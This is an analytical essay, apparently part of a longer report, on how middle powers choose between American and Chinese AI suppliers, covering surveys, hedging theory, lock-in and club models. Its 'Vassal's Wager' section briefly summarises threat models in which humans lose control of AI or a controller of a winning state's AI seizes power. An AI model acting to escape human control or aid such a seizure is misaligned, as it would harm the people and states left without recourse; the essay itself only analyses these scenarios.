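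The question allowed no neutral answer. When another question did, only 6.3% said that ASEAN had to choose between the powers, while 55.2% wanted it to strengthen its own resilience and unity. The close regional result also hides very large differences between countries:

| Country | Would choose China | Trust China to "do the right thing" | Confident in the US as a security partner |
|---|---|---|---|
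| Indonesia | 80.1% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Malaysia | 68.0% | 36.1% | 29.4% |
| Singapore | 66.3% | 36.6% | 20.4% |
| Vietnam | 40.8% | 27.2% | 46.2% |
| Cambodia | 39.0% | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| Philippines | 23.2% | 15.2% | 55.4% |
| Average of all 11 | 52.0% | 39.8% | 42.7% |

Across the 11 countries, choosing China correlates only weakly with trusting it, at about 0.2, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Choosing the United States correlates much more strongly with confidence in it as a security partner, at about 0.8. This fits Walt's view that states are more likely to balance when they expect help. But 11 countries are a small sample, and a general liking for the United States could explain both the confidence and the choice.

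Lin and colleagues suggest that countries with close economic ties to China lean towards it. That may be true of Indonesia and Malaysia, but Vietnam and Cambodia also trade heavily with China, and respondents there preferred the United States.

The survey also asked respondents who expected better relations with either power what could spoil their good impression of it. For the United States, 43.4% chose sanctions, tariffs and other trade measures, up from 21.3% a year earlier. For China, 30.3% chose interference in their country's domestic affairs and 28.0% chose strong-arm tactics in the South China Sea and the Mekong. Joanne Lin, who co-wrote the survey, notes in Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia* that more respondents worry about each power's influence than welcome it.

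None of the survey questions described here is about AI. The surveys can show which power people are wary of, but not whose technology their governments will buy. Someone who dislikes American foreign policy may still want American chips, and Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia Not Choosing Sides but Options* argues that the region needs the United States for technology and investment as well as security.

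### Japan and Indonesia

Japanese and Indonesian opinions of the two AI powers differ sharply. In the Pew survey, 50% of Japanese viewed the United States favourably and 11% viewed China favourably. Among Indonesians, the figures were 29% and 72%. Aggregate power doesn't explain this difference. If states feared whichever power had the larger share of the world's chips and models, both countries would fear the United States more.

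Geography and territory explain part of the difference. China claims the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, and Chinese government ships regularly sail near them. Japan also has a defence treaty with the United States and hosts American bases, so it can expect help. Indonesia is farther from China and has no defence treaty with the United States. Chinese claims overlap with waters where Indonesia has economic rights, but the two countries do not dispute any islands.

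Only 25% of Japanese people have confidence in Trump, but even fewer, 7%, have confidence in China's leader, Xi Jinping. Japan's position seems to rest more on fear of China than on trust in the United States. Similarly, Indonesian respondents in the ISEAS survey were slightly more likely to distrust China than to trust it, yet four in five would choose it if forced. More than half of them had little or no confidence in the United States as a security partner.

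Balance-of-threat theory implies that Japan would accept American chips and cloud services while keeping Chinese suppliers out of important systems. Japan's own language models would then be insurance in case the United States proved unreliable. Indonesia has less reason to pay extra to avoid a Chinese model or cloud provider. Differences in perceived threat should be clearer in the choice of models and cloud services, which both countries can buy from American or Chinese suppliers, than in the choice of chips, which both would have to buy from American firms.

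This prediction depends on governments sharing the fears of the people surveyed. Officials may know more about the risks than the public, or care more about price.

### Can the theory explain any choice?

A common objection to Walt's theory is that it lists four sources of threat without fixed weights, so one can find a threat to fit almost any choice after the fact. Cambodian respondents, for example, trust China more than most in the region do, and their country has no territorial dispute with China, yet 61% would choose the United States. A supporter of the theory could point out that Cambodia recently fought Thailand along their border and might want American help against this nearer threat. But if most respondents had chosen China, the same supporter could have pointed to their trust in it.

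Perceived intentions make this problem worse. Oliver Stuenkel (*Book review*, 2013) credits Walt with making realist theory more sophisticated by including perceptions and intentions, but perceptions are harder to observe than armies. If the only sign that a government feared China is that it sided with the United States, fear can't explain why it chose that side.

Walt could reply that researchers can measure threat separately from choice. Distance, resources and weapons are observable, and officials express their fears in speeches, defence plans and private records that predate an alliance. The ISEAS survey measures trust and choice separately, and the two often diverge, so trust is not just another measure of choice.

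Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Indonesians with a favourable view of the United States fell from 55% to 29%, while the share with a favourable view of China rose from 49% to 72%. Neither distance nor aggregate AI power can explain the swing, because Indonesia's distance from each country did not change and the United States kept its lead in AI. A change in how Indonesians saw the two powers' behaviour is a more plausible cause.

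This reply only partly answers the objection, because Walt accepts that nobody can know in advance which source of threat will matter most in a particular case. The theory therefore explains choices better than it predicts them.

Balance-of-threat theory can make a testable prediction about AI. Suppose Washington cut off a friendly country's access to models while the distribution of chips and models stayed the same. If threat matters, other customers with similar exposure should start paying for a second supplier, whereas they should carry on as before if only power matters. Researchers would have to record beforehand which customers had a workable alternative. Otherwise, defenders of the theory could dismiss any customer that didn't add a supplier as too weak to balance.

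## What counts as hedging?

A government that pays for a second AI supplier may be hedging, or it may only want a better price. Scholars have argued since the 2000s about how to tell the difference. Most of their evidence comes from Southeast Asia's relations with China and the United States.

### From finance to foreign policy

In finance, hedging means holding opposing positions at the same time to reduce the risk of loss in a volatile market (Chan 2026). Suppose a farmer expects to harvest 1,000 tonnes of wheat and signs a futures contract that fixes today's price of $200 a tonne. If the market price falls to $150, the crop loses $50,000 in value and the contract gains $50,000. If the price rises to $250, the contract loses what the crop gains. The farmer ends up with $200,000 either way, but gives up the chance of earning $250,000.

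The contract is a hedge because it gains from the same event that hurts the crop and the farmer accepts a cost for the protection. Haacke, in *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia* (2019), quotes a description of hedging in energy policy as "foregoing maximum possible profit in order to manage and minimize risk". Planting barley alongside the wheat would be diversification, which helps little in a year when both prices fall.

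Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, argues that states hedge much as farmers, commodity traders and fund managers do when stakes and uncertainty are high. The comparison is imperfect because a state's dealings with one power can provoke the other, whereas a farmer's contract does not move the price of wheat.

Foreign-policy scholars started using the term "hedging" after the Cold War. Haacke and Ciorciari's *Hedging as Risk Management* (2022) explains that by the 1990s many smaller states no longer faced an obvious great-power enemy, but were unsure how the United States would use its unrivalled power or how China would rise. Neither balancing nor bandwagoning seemed to describe how they responded.

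### The main definitions

In *Meeting the China challenge* (2005), Goh found two common elements in Southeast Asian states' strategies: they engaged strongly with China and helped keep American forces in the region as a counterweight. She defines hedging as a way to avoid, or prepare for, a situation in which a state cannot settle on balancing, bandwagoning or neutrality. She thought Vietnam and Cambodia hedged because they had few options, while Thailand hedged because it had leverage with both powers.

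Kuik's 2008 definition, in BiblioAsia's *Rising Dragon, Crouching Tigers?*, is the most influential. A hedging state pursues two sets of "mutually counteracting policies" at once. "Return-maximising" policies aim to profit from good relations with a rising power, for example through trade and selective partnership. "Risk-contingency" policies protect the state if relations go bad. They include diplomacy to stop any one power from dominating, and defence partnerships with no named enemy. In later work Kuik looked for a refusal to take sides, signs of both deference and defiance, and a tendency to keep options open. A similar definition quoted by the University of Maryland adds that the state cultivates a fallback position.

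Lim and Cooper, in *Reassessing Hedging* (2015), object that many such policies involve no trade-off, since a state can often trade with China and train with the American navy without doing less of either. They therefore count as hedging only signals that leave the great powers unsure how far the state shares their security interests. Such ambiguity does involve a trade-off, because an uncommitted state forgoes some of the protection a committed partner would get.

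Haacke argues that a government hedges when it believes it faces a risk, and balances or bandwagons when it believes it faces a threat. A risk is something that could go wrong, with some probability and expected harm. A threat comes from an actor that the government thinks already has the means and intention to hurt it. To identify hedging, he looks at how leaders describe the problem, whether their military preparations go beyond surveillance and limited cooperation, and whether it is unclear which side they would take if the risk materialized.

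Haacke applies these criteria to the South China Sea and concludes that Malaysia hedges, because its leaders talk about the danger of escalation, its naval programme is modest, and it exercises with both the Chinese and American navies. Singapore is the only country that earlier writers all called a hedger. But in 2016 its prime minister said of the sea lanes it depends on, "You block one, you die." Haacke takes such language as a sign that Singapore saw a threat, which points towards balancing.

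Scholars also disagree about whether hedging includes seeking gain. Lim and Cooper limit it to managing risk, whereas Kuik includes the pursuit of profit. In *The Hedgers*, Laïdi and Tiberghien (2026) go further and argue that the eight larger states they study, including India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, hedge actively to increase their power and wealth, and change the international system by doing so. In finance, someone who takes two positions mainly to make money is speculating or trading. A state that plays two chip suppliers against each other for a discount is bargaining well, but it has insured itself only if it could manage with either one alone.

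### One purchase, several verdicts

Take a government that buys Nvidia chips for a national data centre and runs a Chinese open-weight model on them.

Kuik's definition fits this case most easily. The government profits from its ties with both powers, and the Chinese model would limit the damage if Washington restricted American ones. The government would count as a hedger if it also avoided taking sides in other matters. Goh's definition is harder to meet because it concerns a state's whole position between the powers. Chips and models are a small part of that position, and the government's choice of them is weak evidence of whether it wants American forces nearby.

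Buying a Chinese model is not hedging under Lim and Cooper's definition, because Washington and Beijing learn little from the purchase about whom the state would support in a crisis. Keeping the model would count as hedging if Washington made defence cooperation conditional on removing Chinese models, since the government would then be giving up some security to keep it.

Whether the choice counts as hedging under Haacke's definition depends on the officials' reason for it. If they picked the Chinese model because it was free, they were saving money. If they picked it in case American access lapsed, they may have been hedging. If they already saw the United States as a threat and wanted to be rid of its technology, they were balancing, although buying American chips from Nvidia would seem inconsistent with that aim.

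The state's purchases alone are not enough to classify it under any of these definitions, so a list of who buys from whom cannot show how many governments are hedging over AI.

### Does the term explain anything?

If every mixture of friendly and protective policies counts as hedging, nearly every state hedges. Haacke and Ciorciari warn that the term then loses its analytical value. Jones and Jenne (2021), in *Hedging and grand strategy in Southeast Asian foreign policy*, call hedging "a residual category" and add that scholars credit supposed hedgers with more strategy than they have. If the term covers both a state that signs a chip deal and a neighbour that refuses one, it cannot explain why they chose differently.

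A table by Haacke compares what scholars had concluded about the same countries. It includes Goh's 2016 article in The Asan Forum, *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers*, and a 2013 study by Chen and Yang. Chen and Yang count a state as hedging if it sees China as a high threat but expects economic benefits, or sees it as a low threat but expects few benefits.

| Does it hedge? | Goh, in The Asan Forum | Lim and Cooper | Kuik | Chen and Yang |
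|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes, heavily | Yes |
| Malaysia | Yes | No | Yes, lightly | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes, heavily | No |
| Vietnam | Moving towards it | No | Yes, heavily | No |
| Philippines | Unsure | No | Moving towards it | No |

Some of the disagreement reflects real change. Rodrigo Duterte became president of the Philippines in 2016 and sought better relations with China, which the earlier studies could not have covered. The disagreement about Vietnam is harder to explain by timing. Vietnam deepened its defence ties with the United States while trading heavily with China. Kuik regards this as heavy hedging, while Lim and Cooper regard it as a growing signal of alignment with Washington.

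Kuik defends the concept by arguing that international conditions explain why states start or stop hedging, while domestic politics explains why they hedge in different ways. This answers the objection if he can specify in advance what a state that stopped hedging would do. Lim and Cooper define hedging so narrowly that they find only four hedgers in Southeast Asia. But their definition also excludes a treaty ally that quietly insures itself against its protector, which is a common worry among America's AI customers.

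Haacke's reply, that risk and threat call for different responses, is the clearest in principle but hard to apply because, as he notes, small states seldom name a great power as a threat. Malaysian officials once described a "conscious and deliberate policy of not viewing China as a threat", so their mild language may have reflected that policy rather than their beliefs.

Another reply to the charge that hedging is an empty label is that hedging can fail. In *When Hedging Fails*, Korolev judges hedgers by whether they keep their territory and their freedom to act. By that standard, Malaysia and Vietnam have succeeded, the Philippines has partly succeeded, and Georgia and Ukraine failed. Researchers can observe whether a state has kept both, but it might have done so because nobody tried to take them rather than because it hedged.

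### Three tests

Parts of these definitions are precise enough to use as tests, even if scholars never agree on the whole.

One test of hedging is whether a state's commitments would offset each other if a specific event it fears occurred. If Washington suspended access to American models, as it did in June 2026, a tax office that could switch to a downloaded Chinese model would keep working. The same model would not help if chip deliveries stopped. The test distinguishes hedging, which involves commitments to both rivals, from neutrality, which avoids commitments to either. Korolev likewise describes hedging as more active than "standoffish neutrality".

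One test of hedging is whether the government knowingly accepts extra costs. It might train engineers on two systems, keep testing a model it rarely uses, or turn down a discount for buying everything from one supplier. Kuik (2024) writes of "politically acceptable trade-offs". Without such costs, a mix of suppliers could be an accident. Haacke and Ciorciari cite a study suggesting that apparent hedging sometimes reflects disagreement between government departments. If a health ministry chose a Chinese model and a finance ministry chose an American one, without knowing about each other's choice, that would be indecision or poor coordination. The best evidence of hedging would be a budget, tender or risk assessment in which the state explains why it paid more. Such documents may be rare, since Kuik calls hedging "a policy that is implemented without pronouncement" (quoted in Korolev).

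The third test is whether the state can still reverse its choices. A state that is slowly bandwagoning may keep a contract with the other power for years, and may even pay extra for it, while moving everything important to one side. An analyst could estimate each year what share of essential services would keep running for six months without American technology, and do the same for Chinese technology. If the share that could run without American technology fell from 60% to 45% and then 25%, the government would be drifting towards Washington, even if its speeches said otherwise. *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)* (Korolev, 2024) proposes stages for measuring how closely two states are aligned, which could be used in the same way.

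The test of whether a government knows about the cost matters for explaining its behaviour, since a backup it has by accident isn't part of a strategy. The test matters less for predicting what would happen in a cut-off, because an unplanned backup still works. A poor state that can afford only one supplier will fail all three tests, whatever its loyalties.

### Tran's "technological swing states"

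Tran (2026) applies these ideas to AI in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, which calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states". They have real technical ability and room to manoeuvre, but not enough power to impose rules on everyone. Because even developers cannot fully explain how their AI models reach an answer, governments rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules. Tran argues that a state trusted by several sides gains influence by providing them. A state may also gain by putting off its choice, since nobody knows which power's technology or rules will prevail.

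Tran describes South Korea's approach as delay and hedging, and explains it by option value, the benefit a state gets from keeping a choice open. In an invented example, a long contract with the right supplier is worth 100 to a government and one with the wrong supplier is worth 20. If each of two suppliers is equally likely to be the right one, committing now is worth 60 on average. If a year is long enough to find out which is right, keeping both for that year at a cost of 15 and then choosing is worth 85. But if the government is already 95% sure, committing now is worth 96 on average, which is more than it would get by waiting.

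South Korea sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024 and depends on the United States for defence. After Washington restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese factories without a separate licence each time. Tran treats the waivers as options that bought the companies time. The Trump administration signalled in mid-2025 that it might revoke them. The waivers gave South Korea more time to decide, but they rate poorly on reversibility because Washington could end them.

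Singapore does better. It works with several powers on separate tasks, which Tran calls selective alignment, and its strengths in data rules, cybersecurity and AI standards are easier to redirect than a chip factory. India tries to change the terms of the debate, an approach called "normative intermediation". For example, it used its 2023 G20 presidency to shift discussion of AI towards development. This may win India influence, but it would not replace a model or chip that a supplier withheld.

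Tran does not assume that any of the three governments acted on a deliberate plan, so the paper cannot show that they knowingly gave something up for protection. It identifies ways a position between the powers could be useful, but does not establish how much protection that position gives.

### Is joint action hedging?

Chan argues that much current middle-power diplomacy is not hedging in the conventional sense, because these governments are trying to depend less on both Washington and Beijing rather than manoeuvre between them. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to "act together". The same month, the EU and India concluded a free trade agreement and a defence and security partnership. The leaders of Japan and South Korea met four times in six months.

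Hedging depends on the two powers being opposed enough that one can offset the other. If both use trade to extract concessions, or if they reach an understanding at smaller states' expense, a second great-power supplier gives little protection because both relationships would go bad at the same time.

Other scholars would still call this hedging. *The Logics and Limits of Hedging in Foreign Policy* (2026), a paper on Brazil and Mexico, defines hedging as reducing the risks of overdependence on "one or more stronger powers", which would cover Chan's cases. *Rethinking Hedging* (2026) argues that small states hedge against an unstable international order as well as against rivalry between two powers.

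Chan's narrower usage is more helpful for AI because buying from both powers and building an alternative to both require different resources and protect against different events. Only an alternative would help if Washington and Beijing raised their prices or tightened their terms together. The two policies can coexist, though. The governments in Chan's examples, which mostly concern trade, energy and defence, still buy technology from at least one of the powers while they look for other partners.

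### Splitting the AI stack between rivals

A government can hedge at one layer of the AI stack and be wholly dependent at another, so the tests have to be applied to each layer.

| Layer | What could offset a cut-off | Main cost | Ease of reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals and energy | Home-generated power; mineral stocks, for states that make chips | Storage and spare capacity | High for stocks, low for power stations |
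| Chips | Chips the state already owns; some Chinese or domestic ones | Idle or slower hardware | Low, since replacing chips takes years and a lot of money |
| Data centres and cloud | A second provider, ideally domestic | Duplicate contracts and copies of data | Moderate, if data and software can move |
| Models | A downloaded open-weight model, kept ready for use | Regular testing and perhaps weaker results | High, if software accepts either model |
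| Applications | Software that works with several models and clouds | Extra development | Depends on the layers beneath |

Chips are the hardest layer to hedge because Huawei makes too few for most states to replace a large American order. Models are much easier, since a government can store a Chinese open-weight model while it continues to use an American closed one.

Vietnam's state-linked technology firm FPT shows how the layers can differ. According to Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia and AI Adoption* (2026), FPT's main computing centre uses Nvidia chips, while the firm offers models through its own domestic cloud. Vietnamese companies have also built local models, such as PhoGPT. These could partly offset the loss of a foreign model, but nothing here would offset the loss of Nvidia's chips. Fulcrum calls such national hedging efforts in the region "only partially successful", since they mostly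 adapt American and Chinese technology rather than replace it.

Splitting layers between rivals protects a state against a cut-off only if the service could run on either supplier alone. Suppose each power has a 10% chance of cutting a customer off in a given year, the two decide independently, and an American cut-off covers both cloud and models. The 10% figure is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it.

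| How the service runs | Chance of no interruption that year |
|---|---|
| American cloud and American model | 90% |
| American cloud and a model hosted in China | 81% |
| American cloud and a downloaded Chinese model | 90% |
| Two complete systems, one American and one Chinese, either of which is enough | 99% |

A state that uses an American cloud and a model hosted in China depends on both powers, because either can stop the service. If each power independently has a 90% chance of maintaining access, the service has an 81% chance of staying available (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). Downloading the Chinese model removes Beijing's ability to switch it off, but Washington still controls the cloud. The downloaded model would still help if Washington restricted only models. Two complete systems provide insurance, since both would have to fail at once to stop the service (1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99), but few governments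 can afford them.

The powers may not decide independently, either. If using a Chinese model doubled the chance of an American cut-off to 20%, the service that combined it with an American cloud would have only an 80% chance of running uninterrupted. An all-American system would then be safer, at least against cut-offs.

Owning chips protects a state from a cut-off more than mixing suppliers does. A downloaded model on the state's own hardware would keep running if either power cut off access, until the hardware wore out or demand outgrew it. Keeping a spare model costs little, but it is useless without spare computing power, which is far more expensive.

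## Do AI's increasing returns favour joining the leader?

Splitting purchases between two suppliers makes sense only while both are worth buying from. That may not last if AI has strong increasing returns, meaning a supplier's advantage grows with its size or with the use of its products. The leading power would then pull further ahead, and a government that delayed joining it might have to accept worse terms.

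### Where the increasing returns come from

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. A hypothetical training run that costs $1 billion works out at $100 per user with 10 million users and $10 per user with 100 million. High fixed costs explain why most states don't train frontier models. They explain less about how states choose between the United States and China, because both countries have home markets large enough to spread the cost.

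AI systems also improve with use, as customers' errors show developers where a model fails. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes the same effect in supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once engineers had experience of flying them. A weaker state's users contribute to this learning, but the improvements probably help people like themselves most. For example, a developer learns more from Vietnamese customers about answering in Vietnamese than in Portuguese.

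Ecosystem effects arise when other people's choices make a product more valuable. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges. A track width is worth more to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same width. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia's chips because so many customers have them, and customers buy the chips partly because the software exists. The effect is weaker for models, since a program that sends questions to one model can often send them to another.

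AI can also speed up AI research, helping the developer with the best model build the next one faster. Segal warns that if this happens while development still takes huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, middle powers will never catch up. This advantage hardly depends on how many customers the developer has, so a government that joins the leader because of it is betting on who will win, rather than seeking the ecosystem that other customers use.

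*The AI Divide*, a *Foreign Affairs* article by Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), connects several of these effects in a loop. Computing power lets American and Chinese companies train better models, which attract more users and revenue, and the revenue pays for more computing power. The loop runs in both countries, so it separates them from other countries more clearly than from each other.

### How a technology can lock in a market

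The economist W. Brian Arthur introduces his model of competing technologies with the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. If somewhat more of them happen to drive on the left, the others have good reason to do the same, and soon everyone does. Nobody could have predicted the side from the drivers' preferences. Arthur published the best-known version of the model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

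In the model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each buys technology A or B and keeps it. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. Each sale of a technology makes it more valuable to later buyers.

| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | *a*<sub>R</sub> + *r* × (sales of A) | *b*<sub>R</sub> + *r* × (sales of B) |
| Type S | *a*<sub>S</sub> + *s* × (sales of A) | *b*<sub>S</sub> + *s* × (sales of B) |

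The *a* and *b* terms are the technologies' values before anyone has bought them, and *r* and *s* are what each sale adds. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a short restatement, places lock-in at the point where A's lead in sales exceeds (*b*<sub>S</sub> − *a*<sub>S</sub>)/*s*. S buyers then abandon their natural preference for B and everyone buys A, so the lead can only grow.

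Suppose that an R buyer values A at 10 and B at 6, that an S buyer does the reverse, and that each sale of a technology adds 1 to its value for later buyers. The market locks in when either technology gets five sales ahead. If they start level, each wins half the time, and lock-in takes 25 sales on average. If A starts three sales ahead, it wins 80% of the time.

Lock-in soon becomes expensive to undo. After 20 more sales, A leads by 25 and an S buyer is better off with A by 21, so a subsidy for B would have to exceed 21 to win that buyer back, although B was worth only 10 to it at the start. The winner need not be the better technology in the long run, because buyers compare the versions on sale, not what each might have become. Arthur also found that expectations can make lock-in more likely, since buyers have more reason to choose A if they expect others to do so.

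If AI worked this way, governments that chose early would help decide the winner, and those that chose late would have to follow. But several of Arthur's assumptions fit AI badly. In his model, nobody owns a technology or sets its price, whereas Washington and Beijing can subsidise their suppliers and restrict sales. Each buyer chooses only once, but a government can replace an AI system much sooner than a power station. The losing technology also stops improving when it runs out of new buyers, while Chinese developers would still have the Chinese market if every other government bought American AI.

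Returns can also diminish. Arthur cites hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as engineers run out of good dam sites. When two competing technologies both have diminishing returns, they normally share the market. Advanced chips may partly work this way for now, because production is so limited that each large order leaves fewer for other customers. Scarcity could sustain some demand for Chinese chips even though the software ecosystem favours Nvidia.

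### When countries join clubs

Unlike Arthur's model, Kikuchi and Liu's *The Power of Non-Superpowers* (2024) includes two superpowers that compete for members. Each offers a "club good", something all members can use at once but outsiders can't. Countries are placed on a line from 0 to 1 according to their institutions, with democracies towards one end and authoritarian states towards the other. A superpower can keep its club good at its own position on the line or move it closer to other countries, which the paper calls compromise.

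A country's net gain from joining is *g*(1 − *d*) − *ρ*, where *g* is how much the country depends on the superpower, *d* is the country's distance from the club good, and *ρ* is its share of the cost. Members split the cost, so *ρ* falls as more countries join.

In one of their examples, the leader is at 0, the challenger is at 1, and three countries of equal size are at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Each has a *g* of 0.5 for both superpowers. If the leader places its good at 1/4, the countries can join one after another:

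| Country joining | Benefit | Share of the cost | Net gain on joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the leader | 0.50 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.375 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Farthest from the leader | 0.25 | 1/4 | 0 |

Kikuchi and Liu assume that a country joins if it would break even. The farthest country joins only because the other two have. It would lose by joining alone, since it would pay half the cost for a benefit of 0.25.

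A cascade can also favour the challenger. If the challenger now places its own good at 1/2, the middle and farthest countries gain by switching to it together. The nearest country would then have to pay half the cost of the leader's club, so it joins them. The leader chooses first and can foresee this, so it places its own good at 1/2. The challenger can then attract nobody and gives up.

This first-mover advantage depends on a rule that countries may join only one club. Kikuchi and Liu point out that if countries could join both, the leader could no longer deter them from joining the challenger's club, because they would not have to give up the leader's club to do so.

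The last row of the next table extends the example to that case. This assumes that the benefits of two memberships add together and that each superpower places its good where it would without a rival.

| Situation | Nearest country | Middle country | Farthest country | Leader | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No challenger exists | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.50 | – |
| Leader deters the challenger | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
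| Countries may join both clubs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Competition between the superpowers helps the middle and farthest countries even though the challenger never forms a club. It hurts the leader's closest friend, because the leader moves its good away from that country to win over the others. All three do at least as well when they can join both clubs. So does the leader, but only because the model leaves out any wish to hold back a rival. A real power that wants to stay ahead has a reason to demand exclusive membership.

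So far, the diplomatic groups on AI are not exclusive, since Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. The cascade towards the leader becomes a serious possibility if Washington or Beijing makes members choose between the groups.

In the model, when countries depend equally on both superpowers, moderate dependence produces a single club under the leader, but high dependence produces two clubs of equal size. When countries depend heavily on one superpower and little on the other, nearly all of them join the one they depend on, which doesn't have to compromise. By analogy, American dominance in chips should attract customers on terms that suit Washington, while closer competition in AI models should leave room for two groups of customers.

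Kikuchi and Liu also simulated the choices of 145 countries between 2006 and 2019. They used trade to measure dependence, economic output to set cost shares and a democracy index to place countries on the line. In the simulation, China's club starts to gain many more members after 2013 and has more than the United States' club in 2017. China's growth helps because a richer superpower pays more of the club's cost. But a member's own growth may drive it out, because its share of the cost rises. Kikuchi and Liu expect India's growth to shift the balance between the two clubs dramatically by 2030.

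The simulation isn't about AI, and its "members" don't represent signatories to an agreement. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Game-Theoretic Model of Superpowers Competing for a Sphere of Influence* (2023), Kikuchi and Liu warn that the model is too general to match the membership of a particular club. The model also assumes no switching costs, which in reality would make it harder for a challenger to win over the leader's members.

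### The case for siding with a power

Winter-Levy and Leicht give a strong reason for weaker states to seek a patron. By their count, the United States and China employ 70% of the world's top machine-learning researchers and have 90% of its computing power. In earlier technological revolutions, countries behind the frontier could gradually adopt the new technology and catch up, but they fear that AI could leave much of the world in "technological vassalage".

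A country that stayed out of AI would still face cybercrime, job losses and better-armed enemies, and would find it harder to defend itself without frontier models. Building data centres at home solves only part of the problem, since their models need updates and their chips need replacing. National developers such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere are still behind the American and Chinese frontier. If governments come to treat the best models as security assets and share them only with close partners, bandwagoning may be the surest way to keep access to them.

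Chatham House says that siding with one power is quicker and simpler than managing several suppliers. It calls the United Arab Emirates "a valued partner, not a vassal state", but few states have as much money and energy to bargain with. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* says mid-sized economies must choose between dependency if they adopt foreign AI and weakness if they limit its use.

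A government can store an open-weight model and run it on chips it already owns, so Winter-Levy and Leicht go too far when they write that AI capabilities "cannot be stockpiled". The stored model does become outdated, which matters most to those who need frontier capabilities.

Winter-Levy and Leicht also have doubts about bandwagoning, because a state that relies on one patron loses its alternatives and suffers badly if the patron's goodwill fades. They think the United Kingdom is bandwagoning, yet the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with it in December 2025 over British food safety standards. They advise middle powers to keep access to imported frontier AI without locking themselves into any one path. They also want Washington to make bandwagoning safer by not using AI access as a bargaining chip. Their argument therefore supports staying close to the frontier more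 than loyalty to one power.

### The Vassal's Wager

The stakes would be higher if AI gave one power a decisive strategic advantage. AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori and co-authors, argues that if AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research and no international agreement stops the race, the power whose AI is best at research will improve fastest and can turn its lead into overwhelming military strength. The paper predicts one of three outcomes: one superpower dominates the world, a trailing superpower attacks before it is too late, or humans lose control of the AI.

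Middle powers can do little to stop this race on their own. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding parts of the chip supply chain, but Amadori and co-authors expect the superpowers to build domestic replacements within a few years. Nuclear threats would be hard to make credible, because the red lines would be vague and enforcing them could be suicidal. A middle power might therefore ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

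The wager succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war, and then respects its ally's sovereignty when nothing forces it to. Amadori and co-authors present the wager as a desperate option because the ally would have no recourse against a patron that powerful.

However, not all of these risks count against joining a patron. If humans lose control of AI, unaligned countries suffer too, so that danger gives states a reason to oppose the race but little reason to stay neutral in it. The risk of war does count partly against joining, because an ally that hosts its patron's data centres may become a target. The choice between joining and staying neutral depends mainly on whether the patron wins and how it treats its allies afterwards.

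A winner's behaviour is hard to predict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a decisive advantage could turn international anarchy into hierarchy. Waltz's reasons for balancing would then no longer apply, and an ally could not threaten to join the other side. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the winning state might also be unstable, because whoever controlled its AI could seize power in a "snap coup". Leaders who made promises to an ally might therefore lose power before they could keep them.

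Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that the United States could make such promises more believable by designing superintelligent AI to refuse orders to crush middle powers. This would also bind later American leaders, provided they couldn't retrain or replace the system. Other governments would need a way to check the design, and a country close to total dominance would have little need to let them.

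### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose one power wins outright with probability *p*, and any outright winner is the current leader with probability 0.8. If one power wins outright, a weaker state ends up with 40 if it sided with the winner, 0 if it sided with the loser and 20 if it hedged. If no power does, the state ends up with 70 if it hedged and 60 if it sided with either power.

Siding with the leader is worth *p*(0.8 × 40) + 60(1 − *p*), or 60 − 28*p*. Hedging is worth 20*p* + 70(1 − *p*), or 70 − 50*p*. Siding with the leader is therefore better only if *p* exceeds about 0.45.

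The value of 40 assumes that the winner mostly keeps its promises. If it keeps fewer of them and its allies end up with 24, siding is worth 60 − 40.8*p*, which is less than hedging is worth at every possible *p*.

| Chance that one power wins outright | Hedge | Side with leader, allies get 40 | Side with leader, allies get 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.0 | 54.4 | 51.8 |
| 40% | 50.0 | 48.8 | 43.7 |
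| 60% | 40.0 | 43.2 | 35.5 |
| 100% | 20.0 | 32.0 | 19.2 |

Even when an outright win is certain, an ally that would get 24 for backing the winner can expect only 19.2, because it still has a 20% chance of having picked the loser. The reward would have to be above 25 for siding to be worthwhile. With a reward of 40, *p* has to exceed 0.71 if the leader's chance of being the winner is 60% instead of 80%.

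The example treats the choice as final, although a state might hedge now and join the leader once *p* has risen. Waiting would be attractive if the race were easy to follow and the leader rewarded states that joined late. But Amadori and co-authors point out that a leader has reason to hide its progress, since a rival that sees it winning may attack. By the time a state had clear evidence of who was winning, the leader might no longer need allies.

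### Are AI leads widening?

The best evidence for a widening lead is the growing role of AI in AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work.

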